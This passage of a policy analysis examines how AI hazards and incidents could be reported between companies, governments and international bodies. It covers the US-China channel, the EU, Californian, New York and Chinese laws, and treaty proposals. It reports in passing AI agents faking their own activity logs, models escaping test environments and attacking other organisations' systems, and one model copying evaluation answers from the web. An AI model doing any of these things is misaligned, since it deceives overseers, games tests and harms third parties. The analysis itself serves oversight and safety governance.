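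Bessent has mentioned wider dangers. He said future talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such protocols could include hazards as well as incidents, but he presented them as a possible topic, not an agreed duty.

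Triolo also pointed out that a government can only pass on what it knows, so both countries would first need domestic systems that require the main companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law of that kind. This weakens the claim that rivals can warn each other without agreeing on anything else, because even if they need to agree on little, each depends on reporting from its own companies.

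### Whether anyone could tell

As with any other notification system, silence is ambiguous, and confidentiality makes it more so. If a year passed after the channel opened with no public mention of it, outsiders could not tell whether the two governments had exchanged no warnings or had exchanged a dozen useful ones and kept them secret, as promised. The governments would know only a little more than outsiders, since each would know what it had sent but not what the other had withheld.

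Operators of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 exchanged test messages every hour, which proved that the line worked. Two governments with a confidential channel for reporting AI hazards could easily do the same, and could publish a yearly count of real messages without describing them. The count would show that the channel was in use, but not that the reports were complete.

Governments are also likely to report incidents through a bilateral channel much more readily than hazards. In LaRoche's example, the government responsible gains by explaining itself first because the other country would notice the intrusion anyway. But if a developer finds a dangerous capability in a model it has kept in-house, the other country will notice nothing, and a warning would reveal both the danger and the developer's progress.

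A scientific panel might hear about neither. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough for global governance, he said China wanted the UN to be the main channel. But China has not publicly offered to pass on what it learns from the Americans, and the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members. NASA's public database shows that confidential reports can add to general knowledge once someone has removed the identifying details. It works because one trusted office holds all the reports and is responsible for publishing from them, whereas the arrangements between companies, institutes and governments have no such office.

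Supporters reply that critics want to start with the last step. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to form a "habit of talking" before an emergency forces them to. Several of the experts who spoke to VOA made similar arguments. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, but he still thought dialogue could build confidence. On this view, officials who have discussed small incidents for two years will know whom to call about a large one and will have some basis for judging whether to believe the answer.

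The record so far gives this reply some support. The single meeting in Geneva did not establish a habit, but in 2026 the two presidents met three times in seven months. On 16 November the US government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and the meeting three days later still went ahead. Putting trade negotiators in charge helps keep the contact regular, but a collapse in the trade talks could also end the AI channel. And a habit of talking about incidents won't necessarily lead to disclosing hazards, because a party has more to lose by disclosing.

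### The server flaws, reported in confidence

In the server-software case, the argument for confidential notification without penalties is strongest within the industry. The developer could tell the other members of the Frontier Model Forum that a model of roughly this strength finds serious flaws in server software, without naming the software or describing the flaws. The other members could then test their own models and hold back any that did the same. The developer could give the software's maintainers the full details so they could write a fix, and its national institute could help confirm the flaws under the same promise of confidentiality. A promise of no penalty would give the developer's managers one less reason to ask for another round of tests before telling anyone.

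The channel to Beijing would be much less useful. Many Chinese servers presumably run the same software, so China would have good reason to want a warning. But the channel as announced is for incidents, and nobody has been harmed. If Chinese specialists received even a bare message that a fix was coming for widely used server software, they would start looking for the flaws, and they would learn something about the American model. If the US government wanted to use the flaws itself, it would send no message, and China would have no way of knowing that a warning had been withheld.

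If the model used one of the flaws to break into a server in China during a test, the US government would have a strong reason to call the Chinese government quickly, say that the break-in was an accident and explain how to stop it. But by then the hazard would have become an incident, and the server's owners would be learning about the flaw because the model had already used it.

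## The case for legal duties on companies, with governments passing reports on

Supporters of compulsory reporting start from Paul Triolo's point that a government can only share what it knows. They want the law to require developers to report hazards to a national authority, which would then pass on what other countries need to know.

*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, applied the argument to the United States and China in October 2026, a month after Trump and Xi endorsed the channel. Lee and Hedlin wrote that even if both governments want to use the channel, the leading AI companies in the two countries do not currently supply the information it would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies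 but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to judge a frontier model. Many of China's most experienced specialists work in private institutes that have no right to demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records.

Supporters prefer a legal duty because voluntary reporting has a mixed record. The US rail regulator set up a confidential reporting system modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined. They also cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's central database. Another study they cite examined laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, and found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms had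 become more careful.

These comparisons make legal duties look a little more effective than they would be for AI hazards. The victim of a faulty medical device or identity theft may complain if the company says nothing, but a hazard in an unreleased model has no victim yet.

### What the laws require

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with binding rules on reporting incidents with general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. The table covers the rules that matter most for frontier developers.

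| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Must a company report a hazard without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
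| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious security breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | AI Office | None of its own, as signing is voluntary | Partly: theft of a model's weights, and a risk report before release |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve injury or worse | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour case | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way, though large developers also send regular risk summaries |
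| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Much as in California |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules of 2025 | Incidents that damage networks, systems or data, above a set level of severity | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | The Cyberspace Administration, sector regulators or police, depending on the operator | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws | No, but separate rules cover software flaws |

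The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. It defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm. The Act sets no deadline in days for reports on general-purpose models, so the deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter also promise to send the AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it in the EU. That report must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which makes it the closest thing in the European rules to a hazard report. But because it isn't due until the model's release, a developer can wait months after finding a hazard and still report on time.

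California's law is narrower than its reputation. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer has to report when:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

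Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Gomez and Machado would raise an international alarm as soon as someone stole a model's weights, but a Californian developer would not have to report the theft until it had led to an injury. Commentators sometimes omit the injury requirement, as when GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes SB 53 as covering the theft of weights and loss of control.

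The break-in at Hugging Face tested the law seven months after it took effect. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR later found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which closely resembles a model deceiving its developer. But the state would also have needed to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, tougher bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

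An incident report in California can be very short. SB 53 requires the state's form to have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the company was using the model internally. The law doesn't require a field for the model's name, and the OECD's form doesn't have one either.

A less noticed clause of SB 53 comes closer to what supporters of hazard reporting want. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells the office. These declarations can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone or spreads beyond the company. A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement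 about catastrophic risk can be fined, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's more closely, but kept a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois also requires audits, which might find incidents that a company omitted from its reports.

China's rules grew out of censorship and network security. An August 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to open complaint channels for users and to report illegal content to the government. The incident rules in the table apply to anyone who runs a network in China, so they would cover an AI company whose agents damaged a computer system. They would not require a company to report a worrying test result. Lee and Hedlin add that the Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control. Officials have also visited Chinese laboratories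 to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so the government may well learn in conversation about hazards that companies have no written duty to report.

### The federal position in the United States

For a little over a year, American developers had to report some hazards to the federal government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. Companies had to report any training of such models, who held the weights, and what testers found when they tried to make the models misbehave. Those test results would have included dangers that had harmed nobody. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

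Nothing binding has replaced it. Two bills that would have helped, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. The accord on superintelligence that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to report those problems to a regulator.

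The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out that the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. The Commerce Department's testing centre could analyse reports, but its budget is only $15 million a year. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

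The Congress that sits from January 2027 may be more willing to act. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat agreed, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin sees some signs of majorities this large for compulsory incident reporting to Congress, although he is less sure of this than of support for tighter chip export controls. Negotiators could also attach AI measures to the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto.

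If a law sent reports to Congress, someone would still have to pass them to the Treasury Secretary, who leads the dialogue with Beijing. Wiblin suggests that Congress question company staff under oath, including about whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. This would need no new law. It would be a crude way to check whether companies' reports are complete, but few better ones exist today.

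### Figures on the industry

These laws focus much more on incidents than on regular figures about AI development. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 training operations. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as having systemic risk. The company's notice alerts regulators early to large models, including some not yet on sale, but the company gives notice only once for each model. Nobody could use these notices to work out how much computing power the company uses in a year or how much of its research is now done by AI.

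California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the law uses it only to decide which developers it covers. Developers don't have to report how many operations they used. Biden's order, by contrast, required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. If the government shared the results, a similar duty today could help the UN panel, which has to rely on outside estimates of publicly known clusters.

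In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The agency also proposed expanding the list of reportable incidents and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. It wrote the proposal after consulting four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation.

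The share of research done by AI is much harder to measure than the computing figure, because someone has to judge who did each piece of work. A company could take the computing figure from its own usage records, and an auditor could compare it with the hardware the company runs. The state would still need to define carefully what counts as automating AI development. A programmer who accepts suggestions from an AI assistant is arguably doing so, and if two companies counted this differently, their figures would not be comparable.

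The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a proposal meant to provide transparency about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. The proposal would let the state cap such work and order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. Both powers might make developers more nervous about what they file, which is again the conflict between learning from reports and punishing the companies that file them.

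The agency wants independent auditors to test models at every stage, and suggests that state officials, rather than companies, might assign the auditors. A METR staff member told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them.

These are still recommendations. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who helped write the 2023 proposal for a scientific panel, said the company was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation.

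### Whether the reports can go abroad

None of these laws appears to require an authority to send a report to a government outside its jurisdiction or to an international body. This is a serious weakness in a view that depends on governments passing reports on.

The EU comes closest to this arrangement. When a national authority receives a report about a serious incident with a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, it has to notify the Commission immediately, so 27 countries already have a working system for passing reports on. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with them. Because the article refers to regulators in other countries, it would not cover a UN panel.

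In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The legislature named no foreign or international recipient, and it told officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report. A San Francisco company's report could therefore reach the Chinese government or the UN only if Californian officials chose to send it to the federal government, and federal officials then chose to pass it on. New York's law also appears not to provide for sending reports abroad.

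Under China's incident rules, reports go up through the state. Its rules on software flaws, in force since 2021, require suppliers of software and hardware in China to tell the industry ministry about a newly discovered flaw within two days. They also bar people who find an undisclosed flaw from giving the details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. The rules therefore make reporting to the government fast and compulsory, but make it illegal for finders to warn most people in other countries.

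From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. So far no authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received from frontier developers. A scientific panel could use the Californian report, but it may contain very little, since the law covers few kinds of event and few companies. If the first count is zero, it will be hard to tell whether there were no incidents or companies did not report them. If the report combines only one or two incidents, it will either reveal which company was involved or leave out most of what other countries would want to know.

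A legislature could fix much of this with a short clause requiring the authority to forward a version of each serious report, without technical details, within a few days, and to record its reasons whenever it decides not to. Officials would still have discretion, but a later inquiry could find out how they had used it.

### Sharing with competitors as well as governments

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, designed a system in which reports go to more than one place from the start. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and a fourth was Hadfield, who later advised California. They divide the information into two streams:

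- Details of how a company builds and uses its models, including training runs still under way, go only to government.
- Information about risks, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards goes to government, to other developers and to independent experts.

A company would describe what a model did without revealing how it trained the model. Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives companies a reason to join. Reports to competitors could leave out the company's name, though Kolt and colleagues accept that readers might guess it from the tests described. Government bodies with good security would receive the name.

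They describe a voluntary and a compulsory version. In the voluntary one, companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. In the compulsory one, the law would protect companies from liability that arose from reporting, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. This combination is sensible because it gives companies a legal incentive to report hazards rather than hide them.

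The proposal covers hazards far better than any law now in force, but it is weak on international reporting because "government" seems to mean the developer's own. Its examples are American and British agencies, and it includes no step at which one of them informs a foreign government or an international panel. The rule of reciprocity might extend to states, so that a country received other countries' reports only if it sent its own. That would give governments a reason to take part, but it would shut out countries with no frontier developers, which have the most to gain from international reporting.

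### Objections and replies

A law that covered every AI hazard could bring officials more reports than they can handle. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses in health care happen up to 300 times as often as harm, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody. Supporters reply that the law can require reports only of serious hazards, leaving the rest to voluntary channels, and can ask for a brief first notice with details to follow, as the EU already does. These answers seem adequate for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies would be reporting, but they would be less convincing if the duty applied to every business that uses a chatbot.

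Companies can also exploit flaws in legal definitions. When US road safety rules were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, the companies gave misleading answers and denied that defects existed. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, companies failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim report that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole, which suggests that legislators can correct drafting mistakes. California is trying to do so now. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom asked for ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list.

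Companies can also face different reporting duties under different laws. A company that has signed the Code could have to report a theft of model weights to the EU within five days, but not to California. Reporting can become fragmented, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements that sometimes overlap. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to let companies follow a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own. Governments could recognise each other's reports in the same way, and the OECD's form might give those reports common headings. But a shared form cannot settle which events companies must report, which is where the laws differ most.

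Perhaps the most troubling objection is that a duty to report bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them. Kolt and colleagues raise this worry themselves, and Wei and Heim note that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Part of the reply is that the law can also make companies look. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for assessing catastrophic risk, and they can be fined for failing to follow them. They can also be fined for hiding an incident or misleading people, but having an incident and reporting it honestly is not an offence under that law. Companies' lawyers will still worry about other laws, especially since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks.

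Finally, some developers are outside these jurisdictions. The EU can regulate foreign companies that want European customers, and few large developers would give up that market. It has much less power over a company that keeps its best model for internal use, or over a foreign developer with no business in Europe. Good national laws in the United States and China would cover most of the danger, because those countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but neither country has one. California and New York are regulating developers in the absence of a federal law, but state governments have no part in talks with China.

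### The server flaws under these laws

Suppose the developer in the server-software case is a large company in California. Nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone, so the company has no critical safety incident to report under either the 15-day or the 24-hour deadline. New York's law would probably give the same result.

The regular summary to the Office of Emergency Services looks more promising, but it could miss the flaws too. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user. The main danger here is that human attackers will obtain the details of the flaws. A company lawyer could correctly argue that this danger falls outside the definition, however many servers are exposed. If the company did include the flaws because the model might also exploit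 them by itself, the office could still learn of them up to three months after their discovery.

In Europe, the company would have to give notice that the model had crossed the computing threshold if it planned to offer the model there. If the company had signed the Code, its risk report would describe the model's ability to find flaws, but only when the company was ready to release the model. By then, the software's maintainers might have issued a fix.

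A Chinese developer could tell the software's supplier about the flaws, even if the supplier were foreign, but could not lawfully give the details to other foreign companies that ran the software. A supplier in China would have two days after learning of the flaws to inform the industry ministry. The Chinese government might therefore know about the flaws within days while most other governments knew nothing.

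The changes proposed in California would help only if the new list of incidents included dangerous capabilities. Adding loss of control would not be enough, because the developer has kept control of the model throughout. Kolt and colleagues' scheme would cover the case, because their examples of reportable events include a system that discovers new flaws in software. The government, the other participating developers and the outside experts would all receive the report, though the company should leave the software's name out of every copy except the government's. If the government then decided to keep the flaws for its own use, no law described here would require it to warn another country.

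## The case for a treaty duty that an international body can check

Governments today have made no international promise to tell other countries when they learn of an AI hazard. Treaty advocates want states to make a binding promise to do so and to let an international body check whether they keep it. National reporting laws would still be necessary, since a government has to hear from its own companies first. But advocates don't want to leave the decision to warn other countries entirely to officials who may gain from silence.

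### Why a promise needs checking

A government can benefit from hiding a hazard, because it can keep software flaws for its own use and conceal its companies' progress. If it promises to report hazards but nobody can check, it can keep those benefits with almost no risk of getting caught. Other governments know this, so they learn very little when it reports nothing.

Without inspections, the absence of a report is only weak evidence that a country has found no serious hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance in any quarter that a rival country has found one. If its government would hide four out of five such hazards, a quarter without a report lowers the estimate only to about 8%. If fear of inspection led it to hide only one in five, a quarter without a report would lower the estimate to about 2%.

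An honest government also suffers when nobody can check its claims. It can't prove that it has nothing to report, and every warning it sends gives a rival useful knowledge, perhaps for nothing in return. Two governments that both want to exchange warnings could easily end up sending none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) predicts similar suspicion over AI chips. If countries volunteered their chips for monitoring, it argues, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

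Countries with no frontier AI developer also have a stake in a reporting duty, because they run much of the same software as everyone else but have little authority over the companies that could warn them. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and identifies three main reasons researchers give for acting internationally: AI-related harm crosses borders, competition tempts states to neglect safety, and the AI hardware supply chain is so international that checking compliance will probably require several countries.

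A company that wants to give a foreign body access to its models may need its own government's permission. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Without a treaty, the administration could presumably reimpose the block.

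### What the proposals would require

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, set out one scheme in Venice in September 2024. Scholefield et al. and Scher et al. each designed a treaty in 2025. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a shorter appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). About 400 researchers published an open letter the following month.

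| | What states or companies would report | To whom | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) | New models (by registering them), disclosures about them, and incidents | National safety authorities, which an international body would bring together | Independent audits of developers, and later methods for states to check each other's claims |
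| Scholefield and colleagues | What auditors need to examine a developer's models, security and management, above a set amount of training computation | An international network of AI safety institutes | Audits |
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips, and training runs above 10^22 operations | A technical body, under a council that starts with the United States and China | Inspectors at data centres, intelligence services, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers |
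| Leaders' call | Serious safety incidents | Other governments | An institution able to "enable verification", which UN members would explore creating |
| Researchers' letter | Security incidents in which containment failed | A new international body, and eventually the public | Not specified |

The IDAIS participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They wanted states to agree on "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, a state could require the developer to get independent experts' approval of its safety case (a detailed argument that the model is safe) before training the model further or releasing it.

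An earlier joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, said that governments lacked "critical" visibility into emerging risks. It recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain level of ability, including copies of open-source ones. Registration would give authorities a list of the models on which they should be receiving reports.

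Under the IDAIS scheme, states would start checking each other only later, partly because researchers still have to develop the methods. The participants proposed global funds for this work. The version of their statement in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the funding target at a third of AI research and development, while in another version it is "a significant fraction". States that ignored the common standards could lose access to other countries' markets.

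Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would rely less on what developers choose to disclose. Audits would be compulsory above the computing threshold, and auditors would see test results for themselves. The safety institutes overseeing the audits could pause a model's development if they found the risk unacceptable. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability a model might have. If a developer found a danger that the auditors had not thought to test for, the institutes would still depend on the developer to report it.

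### How the November 2025 draft handles information

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

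To find the chips, members would combine mandatory reports from chip owners, inspections of sites where they suspected a violation, and intelligence from supply chains, electricity use and informants. A technical body would coordinate the checking under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

Such a body could not be free to withhold information from the American or Chinese government. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties distrust one another and must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", so their agreement supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts. If the technical body kept some of its findings from American officials, they would have to take its word that China was complying. They would probably refuse, and so would Chinese officials in the same position. The drafters accept that verification may leak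 sensitive information and consider the risk worth taking.

This arrangement suits the two leading powers better than it suits countries with no AI industry. It would also reveal more about chips than about hazards, because an inspector could confirm that a data centre was running an approved model without learning that the model had recently found a dangerous flaw. The interviews and whistleblower programmes that the draft proposes for enforcing restrictions on research would be more likely to reveal such a discovery.

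### The researchers' letter

The researchers published their letter on 13 October 2026, after AI models from several companies had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The signatories came from 34 countries and included Hinton and Bengio. By 19 October, 499 people had signed it, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

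The letter, quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, makes three recommendations. Organisations working with models capable of cyberattacks should adopt much stronger containment and, at first, keep those models off the internet by default. An international body should standardise good practice for models that need outside access, and "record and track containment failures". Security incidents involving such failures "must be reported to the body and eventually made public", so that researchers can learn from them and the public can hold someone accountable.

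Under the recommendations, the body would only set safety standards and keep records, although the Reuters headline says it would "enforce" the standards. The recommendations do not specify who must report, how soon, or how the body would learn of unreported failures. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) notes that the letter gives the proposed body no legal power over laboratories. Making reporting mandatory would therefore require a treaty or a set of matching national laws.

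The letter's reporting trigger is broader than California's in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. InfoCom describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed the limits of a test environment and copied the answers to its evaluation from a public website. That would probably count as a containment failure, even though it seems to have done no damage outside the test. But the letter's reporting rule wouldn't cover a model that showed a dangerous ability while staying contained.

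Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Some officials think existing law is enough, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. He may be right, but that is no argument against reporting them, since aviation authorities investigate engineering failures too.

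Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a similar idea, a "technology stability board", with his G7 counterparts in September. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, the board would regulate the testing and release of models and include a way to report incidents.

### What a reporting clause has to settle

None of these texts is detailed enough for an official to know what to send on a given day. A workable clause must specify what triggers a report, when it is due, what it contains, what questions the receiving body may ask, and what happens if no report arrives. The illustrative clause below is not taken from any existing proposal. Its threshold is the OECD's category of serious AI hazard.

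> **Illustration: Article X, Reporting of serious AI hazards**
>
> 1. Each Party shall require developers on its territory to tell its national authority of any serious AI hazard within 24 hours of finding it, even if the hazard has caused no harm or the model is not on sale.
> 2. The Party shall notify the Body within 72 hours of receiving such a report or otherwise learning of a serious AI hazard.
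> 3. The notification shall state what the model did, how testers found the danger, how severe it is, who is exposed and what the developer has done about it. The Party may omit details that would help an attacker or reveal how the developer trained the model, but shall say what kind of detail it has omitted.
> 4. The Body may question any Party at any time, including one that has reported nothing. The Party shall answer within seven days. If the answers leave reasonable doubt, inspectors may examine the developer's test records and interview its staff.
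> 5. Each Party shall declare every quarter how many serious AI hazards its developers and authorities have found, even if the number is zero. If a declaration or an answer is late, the Body shall inform all Parties within two days. A Party that stays silent for 30 days shall lose access to other Parties' reports, except urgent warnings, until it complies.

Under the first two paragraphs, a warning would reach the body within four days of the discovery. A developer could still stall by saying it had only a suspicion and needed more tests. Negotiators could prevent most of this stalling by counting the four days from when a tester first records the result.

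The third paragraph would probably be the hardest to negotiate. It lets a government keep technical details secret but not the existence of the hazard, and it has no general exception for national security. Such an exception would let a government withhold the flaws it most wanted to use, but some governments might refuse to sign without it.

The fourth paragraph matters because inspectors who may only follow up on reports will never visit a country that sends none. The quarterly count in the fifth paragraph gives inspectors a specific figure to check, much as nuclear inspectors start from a state's declaration of its material. The penalty is deliberately mild. IDAIS's suggestion of restricting market access would be a stronger penalty, but other governments might hesitate to disrupt trade over a late filing. Cutting a country off from urgent warnings would be self-defeating, since criminals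 could use its unprotected servers to attack other countries.

### Reporting without limits on development

Most of these proposals combine reporting with restrictions. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs, Scholefield and colleagues would let safety institutes pause them, and the October letter would take some models off the internet. A person can reject all of these restrictions and still want a duty to report. For example, someone who thinks AI should advance as fast as possible has good reason to want a warning when a model finds flaws in the software that runs hospitals.

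Reporting a hazard also requires less evidence than halting work does. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers difficult questions about biology may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Such a result would be a weak reason to halt a company's work, but a good reason to tell other developers and governments what the testers saw.

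Combining the two would also revive the conflict between learning from reports and punishing the companies that file them. It would also be hard to persuade Washington to accept it. President Trump has repeatedly said he does not intend to slow AI with legislation, according to Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI*. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the October letter, said that countries can report incidents together without all adopting the same regulations.

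Scher and colleagues make a serious case for doing more than reporting. They argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous system, because a system that already exists is much harder to control. If they are right, a reporting duty alone might produce an accurate warning of a disaster that nobody could then prevent. Their plan would still begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, and would add restrictions as political support grew.

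### The time a treaty takes

AI develops faster than states negotiate treaties. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted these limits in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. One month before that deadline, no such agreement appears to exist. Even the suggested path put negotiating a binding treaty last, according to Jackson (2025) in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*.

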